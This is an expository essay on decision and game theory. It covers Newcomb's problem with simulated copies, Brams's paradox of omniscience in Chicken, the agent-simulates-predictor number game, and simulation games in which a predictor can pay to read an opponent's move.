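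The better result from weighting by expected number reflects a theorem that Piccione and Rubinstein proved in 1997, which Cooper and colleagues cite. The theorem covers situations in which everything that depends on the player does so through exact copies of her. In these situations, a causal theorist who weights by expected number can always accept the policy that would have been best to adopt in advance. Cooper and colleagues extend this result to many cases without exact copies, but also show that it can fail when a tiny change in the player's policy makes a predictor's behaviour change abruptly.

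Both methods require the player to know how often Omega simulates people. In *A Decision Problem*, a puzzle posted online, Omega offers $1,000 to either the player or a copy of her, but the rules don't specify how it chooses. If the real player receives the offer, she gets $1,000 for accepting and nothing for refusing. If the copy receives it, the real player gets $100 if the copy accepts and $10,000 if the copy refuses. Refusing is better if she has more than about a 9 percent chance of being the copy. One commenter assumed a 50 percent chance and refused, while another suspected that Omega was being stingy and took the money. Both chose correctly given their assumptions, but the puzzle doesn't include enough information to determine which assumption is right.

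The number of simulated copies also matters. If Omega runs three and follows the majority, one copy's choice affects what goes in the box only when the other two disagree.

### Objections to the simulation argument

The calculations assume that the copy wants the original to have the money. The copy will probably cease to exist soon after choosing, so if it cares only about its own future, neither choice benefits it. A player with such selfish preferences should choose as if she were the original, which under causal decision theory means taking both boxes.

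Neal finds this indifference bizarre, since the copy's thoughts are nearly identical to the original's and it never knows that it is the copy. He also doubts that the indifference is coherent. People change from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about her present self would have no reason to care about her own future either. This seems too quick, because people who plan for their future generally expect to remember the present and carry on from it, but the original will remember nothing that the copy does. A copy could therefore care about its own future without caring how much money the original gets. Neal's 2006 version has a better answer. It supposes that the player always meant to give the money to charity, so the copy and the original want the same thing whatever either of them believes about personal identity.

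Another assumption is that the copy is conscious. Neal accepts functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works, not on what it is made of. Without functionalism, a simulation might go through all the right steps and feel nothing. A player who knew she was conscious would then know she was the original, and Neal agrees that she should then take both boxes.

It is also unclear whether accurate prediction requires a copy. Aaronson argues that it does, because the player could base her choice on anything about herself. She might count the letters in the name of her childhood summer camp and take one box if the total is odd. A reliable predictor would therefore have to be able to predict everything else about her, and Aaronson counts any such predictor as another instance of her. One commenter replied that Omega only has to predict which boxes she will take, which may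 involve only a small part of her brain. The commenter added that if Aaronson's solution became famous, Omega could check whether she had heard of it and agreed with it.

The commenter is surely right about moderately accurate predictions. Neal himself describes how a predictor could do much better than chance by sorting people into categories and recording what each category usually chooses. A player who knows only that Omega is right 60 percent of the time therefore doesn't know enough to apply the argument. If Omega relies on statistics, she can't be a copy, and a causal theorist should take both boxes. If Omega perfectly simulates a fifth of the players and tosses a coin for the rest, she has a 1 in 6 chance of being a copy when she weights by the expected number of copies, and she should take one box.

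Neal's view that Omega would need a detailed simulation is more plausible if Omega's predictions must be nearly perfect, because some people's choices might depend on whether a particular memory surfaces or a pencil breaks during a calculation. But he also notes that quantum physics rules out copying a person's exact physical state without disturbing it, so a simulation good enough to predict everyone may be impossible.

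Cooper and colleagues suggest that the argument might not need a literal simulation. If something in Omega's mind is certain to match the player's choice, perhaps she should treat it as a copy of herself and accept that she might be that copy. This would extend the argument to any perfect predictor, but few causal theorists are likely to accept that she might be a prediction that Omega reached without reproducing any of her thinking.

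They can also object that the argument changes the problem, because a player who might be the copy no longer knows that the prediction has already been made. Neal concedes that one could refuse to call this Newcomb's problem, but says that a valid version with very high accuracy would then be impossible.

If Omega sees choices directly, as Boethius thought God does, it doesn't need to simulate the player. Simulation then gives the causal theorist no reason to take one box, even if Omega predicts perfectly. But an Omega that always knows might do so by constantly simulating everyone. In that case, the causal theorist has as much reason to take one box as she would with a predictor that chose when to look but simulated every player.

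## Why can a being that always knows lose at Chicken?

Always knowing what the player will do does not hurt Omega in Newcomb's problem, where it has nothing to lose, but in Chicken it can leave Omega worse off than an ordinary person. Omega will swerve if it foresees the player going straight, and a player who realises this can win by going straight. The political scientist Steven Brams called this the "paradox of omniscience". His book *Superior Beings* (Brams, 2007; first published in 1983) uses game theory to ask how a being with supernatural powers would act differently from ordinary people.

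### How the player wins

As before, each driver gets 0 if both swerve and −10 in a crash, while a driver who swerves alone gets −1 and the other gets 1. The player knows that Omega always knows what she will do, and she reasons as follows:

1. If I swerve, Omega will foresee it. Going straight will then give Omega 1 instead of 0, so it will go straight, and I will get −1.
2. If I go straight, Omega will foresee that too. Swerving will then give Omega −1 instead of −10, so it will swerve, and I will get 1.
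3. I prefer 1 to −1, so I will go straight.

Omega can follow this reasoning, but that doesn't help it. If the player is going to go straight, Omega can only swerve and get −1 or go straight and get −10. They won't both swerve, because Omega would go straight against a player who swerved. In the mixed equilibrium between two ordinary drivers, each expects −0.1, so Omega does worse by 0.9 when it swerves.

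The argument assumes that Omega wants to avoid a crash. Gizmodo's *Why an omniscient foe will always lose a game of chicken* tells the story with an alien called Zentarr, and notes that being all-knowing doesn't make him immortal. If crashing were less bad for Omega than the embarrassment of swerving, its best response would be to go straight whatever the player did, and she would have to swerve.

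The argument also depends on how the player makes decisions. An evidential decision theorist will accept all three steps, because her choice is perfect evidence of what Omega does. A causal decision theorist may not, because if Omega's prediction is already in the past, she will treat Omega's move as settled. She should then go straight only if she thinks the chance that Omega is going straight is less than 10 percent. If she expects to go straight, she will be sure that Omega is swerving, so going straight will be best. But if she expects to swerve, she will be sure that Omega is going straight, so swerving will be best. Either expectation supports itself, so she could swerve and lose.

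She could avoid this by committing herself early enough to influence the prediction, as in Newcomb's problem, but if Omega has always known, there may be no time early enough. Her position is better if Omega sees the future as Boethius thought God does, so that her choice causes Omega's knowledge of it. Going straight would then cause Omega to swerve, so even a causal decision theorist should go straight.

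### What the result depends on

A player who accepts the three-step argument above is sure to beat Omega under three conditions:

- Omega always knows what the player will do.
- Omega makes its best response to what it knows.
- The player knows both of these things.

If Omega has no foreknowledge, the player faces an ordinary driver. She can still win by going straight, but she can't be sure of it.

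The foreknowledge doesn't have to be perfect, though. Suppose Omega's predictions are right with probability *r*, whichever move the player makes, and Omega always acts on them. Her expected payoffs are:

- if she goes straight: *r* × 1 + (1 − *r*) × (−10) = 11*r* − 10
- if she swerves: *r* × (−1) + (1 − *r*) × 0 = −*r*

Going straight is better when *r* is above 5/6, or about 83 percent. At 90 percent accuracy she should still go straight, although she loses 0.1 per game on average because one game in ten ends in a crash. She comes out ahead on average only if Omega is right more than 10/11 of the time, or about 91 percent.

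Now suppose that Omega foresees everything but always goes straight instead of making its best response, and the player knows this. She would get −10 by going straight and −1 by swerving, so she swerves and Omega gets 1. This Omega knows exactly as much as the one that lost. Whether a being that always knows could bind itself in this way is a separate question. Brams instead proposes letting both sides make further moves after their first choices, but Jordan, a philosopher of religion, rejects this.

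The player's own knowledge matters just as much. The paradox, as stated in *Game theory and omniscience* (Jordan, 2023), is that omniscience is a disadvantage in certain games if the opponent knows about it. Suppose the player takes Omega for an ordinary driver and goes straight one time in ten, as in the mixed equilibrium. Omega foresees her choice each time, so it goes straight in the nine games where she swerves and swerves in the one where she goes straight. It never crashes, and its average payoff is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8.

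| What Omega faces | Omega's expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Two ordinary drivers in the mixed equilibrium | −0.1 |
| Omega always knows, and the player doesn't suspect it | 0.8 |
| Omega always knows, and the player relies on it | −1 |

Foreknowledge therefore raises Omega's payoff by 0.9 when the player is unaware of it and lowers Omega's payoff by the same amount when she relies on it.

Besides knowing that Omega foresees her choice, the player needs to be fairly confident about how it will respond. Suppose she thinks there is a probability *s* that Omega is the stubborn kind that always goes straight. Swerving gives her −1 with either kind. Going straight gives her, on average, (1 − *s*) × 1 + *s* × (−10), or 1 − 11*s*. This is better than −1 only if *s* is below 2/11, or about 18 percent.

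A reckless driver who always goes straight would also beat Omega without knowing anything about it. The player's knowledge matters because it gives a sensible player a reason to go straight too. Brams therefore says, in his chapter *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, that guaranteeing the result requires both the being's omniscience and the person's awareness of it.

Omega loses because the player knows that it can predict her choice. If nobody suspected this ability, Omega would have the same foreknowledge without the loss. Brams also reports Vladimir Lefebvre's suggestion that foreknowledge is valuable in itself and that the loss is unavoidable for a being that has it, but the unsuspected Omega is a counterexample to the second part.

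### Which other games are vulnerable?

Brams looked for the paradox in all the simplest two-sided games. Each side has two possible moves and ranks the four outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst) without ties. There are 78 such games, counting games that differ only by swapped rows, columns or players as one. In six of them, including Chicken, the player can use Omega's foreknowledge to get her best outcome while Omega gets less than its own best.

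Brams counts only games in which neither side has a *dominant strategy* that would lead to this outcome anyway. A dominant strategy is a move that is better than the alternative whatever the other side does.

These conditions give the six games a common structure. Omega has no dominant strategy, so its best response depends on what the player does. In effect, the player chooses between two outcomes, one for each of her moves. One is her favourite, and the other must be Omega's, because Omega would never pass up its best outcome when her move made it available. Since the player has no dominant strategy either, both outcomes are Nash equilibria. Each side can arrange its remaining ranks in three ways, which gives nine combinations, or six games if we count those that differ only by swapping the two sides as one.

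The six games are therefore those with two equilibria in which each side gets its best outcome in a different one. One of the other five is usually called Battle of the Sexes. Suppose Omega and the player want to spend the evening together, but she prefers a concert and Omega prefers a football match. Omega's rank comes first in each cell.

| | Player goes to the concert | Player goes to the match |
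|---|---|---|
| Omega goes to the concert | 3, 4 | 1, 1 |
| Omega goes to the match | 2, 2 | 4, 3 |

The player goes to the concert, knowing that Omega will foresee this and prefer to join her. She gets her best outcome and Omega gets its second best.

This defeat is much milder than the one in Chicken. If we treat the ranks as payoffs, there is also a mixed equilibrium in which each side goes to its own favourite event three times in four and expects 2.5. Omega gets 3 by following the player to the concert. So Omega can be vulnerable in Brams's sense, because it gets the less favourable of the two pure equilibria, and still do better than it would in the mixed one.

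Brams found two further games in which the player gains less. She gets only her second-best outcome and Omega gets its third best, even though another outcome would be better for both of them. In one of these games, the player ranks the outcomes exactly as she does in Newcomb's problem:

| | Player takes one box | Player takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Omega fills the opaque box | 2, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Omega leaves it empty | 1, 1 | 4, 2 |

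This Omega most prefers that the player take both boxes and find the opaque one empty. If she takes only the opaque box, it prefers that the box be full. Its best responses therefore match Omega's usual rule in Newcomb's problem.

Without foreknowledge, Omega would get its best outcome. Taking both boxes is a dominant strategy for the player, so Omega would expect her to do it and leave the opaque box empty. But if Omega always knows what she will choose and she relies on this, she can take only the opaque box. Omega then has to fill it and gets only its third-best outcome. Both would do better if Omega filled the box and she took both, but that can't happen because Omega would foresee her taking both and leave the box empty.

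The player's decision theory matters here. A causal decision theorist will take both boxes, so Omega's foreknowledge doesn't harm Omega. Only a one-boxer can exploit that foreknowledge.

### A number game

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) discusses a similar problem that Vladimir Slepnev described in 2011. A human and an AI agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither receives anything. The agent can simulate the human completely, while the human can't simulate the agent but has heard that it is a very powerful predictor.

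The human reasons that the agent will predict whatever number she writes and then write the largest number that keeps the total at 10, so she writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1. She gets $9 and the agent gets $1, even though the agent is the stronger reasoner.

The human should write 9 rather than 10, because 9 leaves the agent just enough to make cooperation worthwhile. If she wrote 10, the agent would get nothing whatever it wrote, so it would have no reason to choose 0, the only number that would let her collect her $10.

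If neither side could predict the other, any two numbers adding up to 10 would be a Nash equilibrium. They might well settle on 5 each, but the rules don't require it. Once the human knows about the agent's predictive power, she can pick the equilibrium she likes best, except the one that leaves the agent with nothing.

Soares and Fallenstein worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI safety. Their agent follows updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to choose the best policy for responding to whatever it might observe, rather than observe first and then choose the best act. They had hoped such a theory would avoid the failures of causal and evidential decision theory, and found it unsatisfactory that more predictive power could harm an agent. They suggest that the human has a kind of "first mover advantage" because she cannot predict the agent.

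### When the agent simulates the predictor

Slepnev's 2011 post discussed "agent simulates predictor", a problem Gary Drescher had raised. It is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent choosing the boxes is more powerful than the predictor. The predictor can't simulate the agent in detail, but it understands in general terms how the agent reasons and how much computing power the agent has. The agent can simulate the predictor completely.

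The agent simulates the predictor to work out whether it filled the opaque box. It then treats the contents as fixed and takes both boxes, because doing so is worth $1,000 more whether the opaque box is full or empty. The predictor can't run the agent's calculation, but it can work out that an agent like this will take both boxes, so it leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets $1,000. A less powerful agent that couldn't simulate the predictor might have taken one box and received $1,000,000.

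The predictor, now the weaker side, is in the same position as the human in the number game. In both games, the weaker side understands how the stronger side will respond, and the stronger side takes the weaker side's move as given and chooses its best response. The main difference is that the human writes 9 to enrich herself, while the predictor gains nothing by leaving the box empty and is only trying to predict correctly.

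Using the result of simulating the predictor to choose hurts the agent. In principle, the agent could run the simulation and ignore the result, but the formal decision theories under discussion at the time had no way to make an agent disregard something it had proved, even if it could also prove that using the result would cost it money.

### Explaining the weaker side's advantage

People on LessWrong discussed the number game in 2015 under a post called *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*. The post lowers the maximum total to 3 and considers a choice between writing 1 and 2. If both write 2, they get nothing. Otherwise, each gets the number they wrote.

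Commenters pointed out that this game is much closer to Chicken than to the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but here someone who knows that the other will write 2 does better by writing 1. The game isn't quite Chicken, because someone who writes 1 gets $1 whatever the other writes, whereas a driver who swerves does better if the other swerves too.

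The stakes are also lower. Writing 1 guarantees $1, while writing 2 pays $2 if the predictor foresees it and nothing otherwise. The weaker player should therefore write 2 whenever the predictor is right more than half the time. In Chicken, the possibility of a crash raises the necessary accuracy to 83 percent.

One of the commenters' explanations for why the weaker side wins was that being predictable works like a binding commitment. The economist Thomas Schelling had written about how people can gain by visibly giving up some of their options. When the predictor sees that the human won't write a low number, it has no reason to write a high one. Another commenter objected that the human hasn't committed herself to anything and is simply making a move.

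That objection is correct as far as it goes, since nothing physically prevents the human from changing her mind. But a perfect predictor would have foreseen any change, and she has no reason to make one. Once the agent has written 1, the human can't do better than 9, and once Omega has swerved in Chicken, going straight gives the player 1 instead of 0. The same is true in all six of Brams's vulnerable games, because the player's favourite outcome is an equilibrium.

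In Newcomb's problem, once Omega has filled the opaque box, the player would get more by taking both boxes. She therefore needs either a real commitment or a decision theory that tells her to leave the $1,000 in the other box. Commitment is a good explanation of the weaker side's advantage, but Newcomb's problem, unlike Chicken, requires her to hold to a choice she would otherwise want to change.

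Some suggested instead that the human is a perfect predictor too, because she correctly predicts that the agent will write 1. On this view, both sides predict equally well, and the agent loses because it can only react. Others replied that the human knows only that the agent is accurate, and that she would have no idea what number to expect from an opponent that was bad at predicting.

The human correctly predicts the agent's move by combining her own choice with the agent's *response rule*, which specifies what the agent will do for each prediction it might make. She knows that the agent will write 1 if she writes 9, and 6 if she writes 4, but she can't tell which number it will write until she has chosen her own. She bases her choice only on the rule, and the agent's move depends on that choice. Her knowledge of the rule is essential, but it is a different kind of knowledge from the agent's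 prediction of her move.

Some commenters thought ignorance or stupidity was itself the advantage. One observed that a rock resting on a car's accelerator could beat any intelligent opponent at Chicken. This started an argument about whether a rock can win a game when it has no preferences. Another said a person who reacts slowly, judges badly or panics could illustrate the same point.

If the player also knew Omega's move automatically and always made her best response to it, each side's move would depend on the other's. She could go straight while Omega swerved, or swerve while Omega went straight, and either outcome would be consistent. Neither side would have a clear advantage. The player therefore benefits from not knowing Omega's move, because she doesn't have to adapt to it.

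The rock succeeds because nothing Omega does will change its course, and a lack of intelligence is only one way to achieve that. Ignorance alone isn't enough, because a cautious driver who knew nothing about Omega would probably swerve, and Omega would win. Ignorance also isn't necessary, because a player who knew Omega's move and ignored it would do just as well as one who didn't know it.

### Following without moving second

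One commenter noted that the number game would turn out the same if the human wrote down 9, showed it to the other player and left the room. The other player would then write 1 without having to predict anything. The simplest explanation of Omega's defeat is that a being that always knows the player's move, and always makes its best response, is in the position of a follower who sees the leader's move before choosing.

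The follower in Chicken is the driver whose move depends on the other's, so Omega can be the follower without acting later than the player. Both drivers can move at the same moment, and Omega may have known what the player would do before she was born.

In one case from the LessWrong discussion, the follower even acts first. In the Ultimatum Game, one person proposes how to divide $10, and the other either accepts the division or refuses it, leaving both with nothing. The proposer usually has the advantage, because a responder who cares only about money will accept $1 rather than get nothing. But suppose the proposer is an always-knowing being, and the responder has firmly resolved to refuse anything less than $9. The being foresees this, so it follows her commitment by offering $9 and keeping $1.

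Another commenter replied that she could make the same resolution against anyone. But an ordinary proposer wouldn't know about it and would probably offer less, so she would have to choose between giving up her resolution and losing the money. Even against an always-knowing being, she needs more resolve than the player does in Chicken, because she has to be someone who would turn down $5.

An ordinary person can sometimes avoid being the follower by not finding out what the leader has done. If someone offers to show him a piece of paper with a 9 on it, he can leave before she turns it over. A predictor that chooses when to read minds might do something similar. A predictor that always knows can't, because it has the player's answer as soon as there is one.

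## What changes if Omega may choose not to look?

Suppose Omega can read the player's mind before a game of Chicken but may choose not to. Omega now has a way to win: if the player expects it to go straight without looking, she should swerve, and if Omega expects her to swerve, it gains nothing by looking. The player can still win if both sides expect her to go straight and Omega to swerve. How much the option helps Omega depends on how much looking reduces its payoff and on what the player knows about whether it looks.

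### The simulation game

Kovařík and colleagues define a simulation game as an ordinary game in which one side has an extra move. At a cost *c*, it can see what the other side is about to do and then make its best response. Their examples involve AI agents, whose code another party could run beforehand, but the definition fits a mind-reader equally well. The cost might be Omega's time or effort, and it can also be zero, or negative if someone pays Omega to look.

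The player knows that Omega can look and how much looking would reduce Omega's payoff, but she doesn't find out whether it has looked. If Omega looks, it learns her actual move, even if she decided by tossing a coin. A follow-up paper, *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024), distinguishes this from learning only the probability of each move. The extra move consists of looking and then playing the best response, so Omega can't look and then go straight regardless.

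In Chicken, this gives Omega three moves against the player's two. Omega's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Player swerves | Player goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Omega swerves without looking | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Omega goes straight without looking | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |
| Omega looks | 1 − *c*, −1 | −1 − *c*, 1 |

An ordinary driver has only the top two rows. An Omega that always knows and plays its best response has only the bottom row, with *c* equal to zero. An Omega that can choose whether to look can use all three rows.

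The table and the rest of this analysis assume that the player accepts the bottom row, where Omega's move will fit hers if it looks. An evidential decision theorist will accept this. A causal decision theorist who thinks of the prediction as past may not, for the same reason that she might swerve against an Omega that always knows.

Economists had already studied similar games as models of spying. *Games with Espionage* (Solan and Yariv, 1998) lets players buy unreliable information about what their opponents have decided. *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (Young and Belmonte, 2020) instead gives players an "oracle" that is always right but doesn't always answer. The more a player pays, the more likely the oracle is to answer. Omega's choice between paying *c* for a guaranteed answer and paying nothing is a simple case of this.

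### What is a look worth?

The *value of information* is Omega's expected payoff if it learns the player's move before choosing its own, minus its expected payoff from the best move it could make without looking. This difference does not include the cost of looking.

Suppose the player goes straight with probability *q*. Omega's expected payoffs are:

- if it looks, before the cost: (1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × (−1) = 1 − 2*q*
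- if it goes straight without looking: 1 − 11*q*
- if it swerves without looking: −*q*

When *q* is below 0.1, Omega's best move without looking is to go straight. The value of information is then (1 − 2*q*) − (1 − 11*q*), or 9*q*. Looking changes Omega's move only when the player is going straight, and it then replaces a crash worth −10 with an embarrassment worth −1, a gain of 9.

When *q* is above 0.1, Omega would swerve without looking, and the value of information is (1 − 2*q*) − (−*q*), or 1 − *q*. Looking helps only when the player is swerving, because Omega can then go straight and get 1 instead of 0.

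| Chance that the player goes straight | Omega's best payoff without looking | Payoff with a free look | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Looking is worth the most to Omega, 0.9, when the player swerves as often as an ordinary driver in the mixed equilibrium, which leaves Omega indifferent between its two moves. Looking is worth nothing when she is certain to swerve or certain to go straight, because Omega would only confirm what it already expected. Young and Belmonte make the same point about games in general.

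Omega should look if the value of information is greater than *c*, and shouldn't if it is less. Omega is willing to mix looking and not looking only if the two are equal.

For a fixed *q*, the value of information is never negative, because the best response to the player's actual move is at least as good as any move Omega could make without looking. But the power to look could still harm Omega, because a player who knows that Omega can look may choose a different *q*.

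### Three equilibria in Chicken

If looking costs more than 0 but less than 0.9, the game has three equilibria.

In one equilibrium, Omega goes straight without looking and the player swerves, an outcome Omega can't get if it always knows her move. Omega gets 1. If it looked, it would see that she was swerving and still go straight, but it would get only 1 − *c*. The player gets −1, and she would crash if she went straight.

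In another equilibrium, Omega swerves without looking and the player goes straight. Omega gets −1 and would get −1 − *c* by looking. The player gets 1, her best possible result.

The remaining equilibrium is mixed. Omega sometimes looks and otherwise goes straight without looking, while the player usually swerves but occasionally goes straight. For the player, an Omega that goes straight without looking is the same as the stubborn kind that always goes straight. She is therefore indifferent between her moves, expecting −1 from either, when there is a 2/11 chance that Omega doesn't look. So in this equilibrium Omega looks 9/11 of the time, or about 82 percent.

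For Omega to be indifferent as well, the value of information must equal the cost of looking. That means 9*q* = *c*, so the player goes straight with probability *q* = *c*/9. If looking costs 0.09, for example, she goes straight in one game in a hundred. The two crash about once in 550 games, when she goes straight and Omega has not looked.

| Equilibrium | Omega's expected payoff | Player's expected payoff |
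|---|---|---|
| Omega goes straight blindly, player swerves | 1 | −1 |
| Mixture | 1 − 11*c*/9 | −1 |
| Omega swerves blindly, player goes straight | −1 | 1 |

The mixture is good for Omega when the penalty for looking is small. With a penalty of 0.09, Omega expects 0.89, while the player does no better on average than if she always swerved and lost. With a penalty close to 0.9, Omega's payoff falls almost to −0.1, which is what each driver expects in the mixed equilibrium of ordinary Chicken. The player still expects less than that.

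The mixed equilibrium of ordinary Chicken no longer holds. It requires the player to go straight one time in ten, which makes a look worth 0.9 to Omega. If looking reduces Omega's payoff by less than that, Omega will look, and the player would then do better by always going straight.

The value of information also equals the cost when *q* is 1 − *c*. Omega would then be indifferent between looking and swerving blindly. But the player would have no reason to mix, because going straight gets her 1 either way.

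### Why doesn't Omega always look?

In each of these equilibria, Omega at least sometimes doesn't look. If it always looked, the player would go straight. Omega could work this out, swerve, and save the cost of looking.

*The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005) applies the same reasoning to two rivals who spend effort to win a prize. One moves first, and the other may pay a small fee to see how much effort the first has made. In this model the leader always has a single best level of effort. The follower can deduce it, so has no reason to pay to see it. But if the follower never looks, the leader can't influence the follower by moving first, so the leader's advantage disappears entirely, however small the fee.

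If Omega may choose not to look, the player in Chicken keeps some of her advantage, because her victory is an equilibrium even between ordinary drivers. She can still win if Omega expects her to go straight. But she loses the guarantee of winning that she has against an Omega that always looks and responds, because she now has to guess how Omega will behave.

Omega can therefore win if it may choose not to look, but the game's payoffs also allow the other player to win. Something else, such as habit, reputation or a visible commitment, has to settle which outcome the two expect.

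The option not to look may be of little use to Omega if its reputation leads everybody to expect it to look. If the player thinks Omega will either look or go straight blindly, she should go straight whenever she is more than 9/11 sure that it looks. She might easily be that confident if Omega has spent years predicting everyone it meets in Newcomb's problem. She would then go straight, and if Omega realised this, it would have to swerve whether or not it looked.

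### The catch in free looking

In these stories, Omega usually reads minds without effort, so *c* is zero. This causes a problem that doesn't arise when *c* is even slightly above zero.

A move *weakly dominates* another if it is never worse and is sometimes better. With *c* at zero, looking weakly dominates going straight blindly. Both moves give Omega 1 if the player swerves, but if she goes straight, looking gives it −1 and going straight blindly gives it −10. Looking also weakly dominates swerving blindly, since it gives Omega 1 instead of 0 if she swerves, and both moves give it −1 if she goes straight.

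Omega's victory remains a Nash equilibrium, because Omega can't improve on 1 as long as the player is certain to swerve. But if there is any chance that her foot will slip or that she has misunderstood the game, Omega does better to look, and once she expects it to look, she should go straight on purpose.

Game theorists test for this weakness by asking whether an equilibrium is *trembling-hand perfect*, which roughly means that it still holds when each side has a tiny chance of making any move by mistake. Suppose looking carries no penalty and no single move is a best response to everything the other side might do. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in every trembling-hand-perfect equilibrium, the side that can look then always does so, and the other side acts as leader. Chicken meets the condition on moves, so the player wins in every such equilibrium. By this standard, a predictor that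 can choose whether to look, without penalty, does no better than one that always knows.

If looking reduces Omega's payoff by any positive amount *c*, Omega gets 1 − *c* by looking when the player swerves, which is less than the 1 it gets by going straight without looking. Omega's winning equilibrium then becomes *strict*, meaning that either side would do worse by changing its move.

The protection is proportional to the cost, though. Omega will keep going straight without looking if the chance that the player goes straight is below *c*/9. With a cost of 0.45 it can tolerate a 5 percent chance, but with a cost of 0.0009 only one in ten thousand. Omega is therefore safer when mind-reading has a small cost than when it has none, and safer still when the cost is fairly large.

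The player's victory is more stable than Omega's. Suppose Omega expects to swerve but begins to doubt that she will go straight. It may then decide to look, but if she is going straight, it will still swerve, so its doubts give her no reason to change her move. The same kind of doubt can end Omega's victory, because she swerves only while she thinks it is fairly likely that Omega isn't looking.

Morgan and Vardy (2013) find that in many standard games, if the follower must give up a small part of its payoff to see the leader's move, the leader does no better than if the move were hidden. The leader's advantage returns in models where players are boundedly rational. This suggests that in Chicken, a player who sometimes makes mistakes could benefit from them, because they give Omega a reason to look.

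Omega's curiosity could have a similar effect. Young and Belmonte cite an experiment by Eliaz and Schotter in which people paid for information about their situation even when it made no difference to their choice. An Omega with this habit would often look at players who were almost certain to swerve. If it looked more than nine times in eleven, and players knew this, they would start going straight.

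### From subsidised to prohibitive looking

Kovařík and colleagues also work out how equilibria change with the cost in games other than Chicken.

When someone pays Omega to look, so that *c* is negative, looking is strictly better for Omega than any other move, whatever the player does. The game becomes a commitment game with the player as leader. An Omega that is paid to look but may choose not to therefore behaves exactly like one that has to look.

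They use Chicken as an example and say that a subsidy could be bad, neutral or good for the side that looks, depending on which equilibrium the two sides would otherwise have reached. This assumes that the mixed equilibrium is worse for both sides than either of the other equilibria. In the version of Chicken used here, the mixed equilibrium gives Omega −0.1, which is better than the −1 it gets when the player wins. Apart from the subsidy, the change can only hurt Omega or leave it where it was.

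At the other extreme, the cost of looking can be so high that Omega never looks, and the game is then the same as if it couldn't. This is certain to happen once the cost exceeds the difference between Omega's best possible payoff and the highest payoff it can guarantee itself. In Chicken that difference is 1 − (−1), or 2, but Omega stops looking at any cost above 0.9, because the information is never worth more than that.

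Between these extremes, an equilibrium of the original game survives if and only if the cost of looking is at least the value of information in that equilibrium. If neither side acts at random, looking is worth nothing, so the equilibrium survives at any cost, even zero. This is why either side can still win Chicken when Omega can look. The mixed equilibrium survives only if the cost is at least 0.9.

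| Cost of looking | Equilibrium outcomes in Chicken |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Player wins |
| 0 | Either side can win, but only the player's victory is trembling-hand perfect |
| Between 0 and 0.9 | Either side can win, or Omega sometimes looks |
| Above 0.9 | The three equilibria of ordinary Chicken |

Omega looks 9/11 of the time in the mixed equilibrium, whether looking reduces its payoff by 0.8 or by 0.001. Omega's probabilities have to keep the player indifferent between her moves, and her payoffs don't depend on that reduction. The player, however, goes straight less often as the reduction gets smaller.

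Kovařík and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. Every game has a finite number of costs of looking at which the character of its equilibria changes. As the cost varies between two neighbouring points, there is an equilibrium in which the looking side's strategy stays the same while the other side's probabilities change at a steady rate. Chicken has two such points, 0 and 0.9, but other games can have far more. If two friends want to meet at one of ten cafés, each of which they value differently, there can be at least 1,024.

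For almost all possible payoffs, the equilibria are also simple when looking reduces the looker's payoff only slightly. Each side either always makes the same move or randomizes between exactly two, and the side that can look does so with probability less than 1.

### A game in which Omega is better off without the power

In Chicken, giving Omega the option to look, with a penalty for using it, doesn't create any outcome worse for Omega than those it already faced as an ordinary driver. In some other games it does. Extra information can't harm someone deciding alone, because they can ignore it, but as Game Theory 101 explains, it can harm a player when other people choose their moves with that information in mind.

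Kovařík and colleagues give a small example they call the commitment game. Omega chooses up or down, and the player chooses left or right. Omega's payoff is again listed first.

| | Player chooses left | Player chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Omega chooses up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Omega chooses down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose first that Omega can't look. Left is better for the player whatever Omega does, since it gives her 3 instead of 2 if Omega chooses up and 1 instead of 0 if Omega chooses down. Omega therefore expects left and chooses down. It gets 2, its best possible payoff, and she gets 1.

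Now suppose Omega can look without lowering its payoff. If it looks and sees that the player will choose left, it will choose down, and she will get 1. If it sees that she will choose right, it will choose up, and she will get 2. A player who expects Omega to look should therefore choose right, which leaves Omega with only 1.

Omega doesn't have to look, but once the player has chosen right, the most it can get is 1, which it gets either by looking or by choosing up blindly. Their strategies are an equilibrium as long as Omega looks at least half the time. If it chose up blindly more than half the time, the player would go back to left in the hope of getting 3.

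When looking is free, the old equilibrium, in which Omega gets 2, still exists, but it isn't trembling-hand perfect because looking weakly dominates choosing down blindly. Omega's victory in Chicken has the same weakness. If someone pays Omega to look, the old equilibrium disappears, and Omega gets 1 plus the payment.

A small penalty for looking restores the good equilibrium but doesn't remove the danger. If looking lowers Omega's payoff by 0.1, Omega does strictly best by choosing down without looking when it expects left. But there is also an equilibrium in which the player chooses right 95 percent of the time, and Omega looks half the time and chooses up without looking the other half. The player chooses left just often enough that the expected benefit of looking is exactly 0.1. Omega's expected payoff is then 0.95, and the player's is 2.

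This fits a result by Várdy that Morgan and Várdy summarise. In games with a limited number of moves, a small cost of observation destroys the leader's advantage if neither side acts at random. If they may act at random and the cost is low enough, the advantage can return, because an unpredictable leader is worth watching. The player in the commitment game similarly gains by being almost completely predictable.

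### Is it the information that does the harm?

Neyman (1991) argues in *The positive value of information* that examples like this compare two different games. The player knows that Omega can't look in one game and that it can in the other. Neyman instead places both situations in one larger game where the players may be uncertain which situation they are in. If only one player's information improves, that player can't be worse off in equilibrium.

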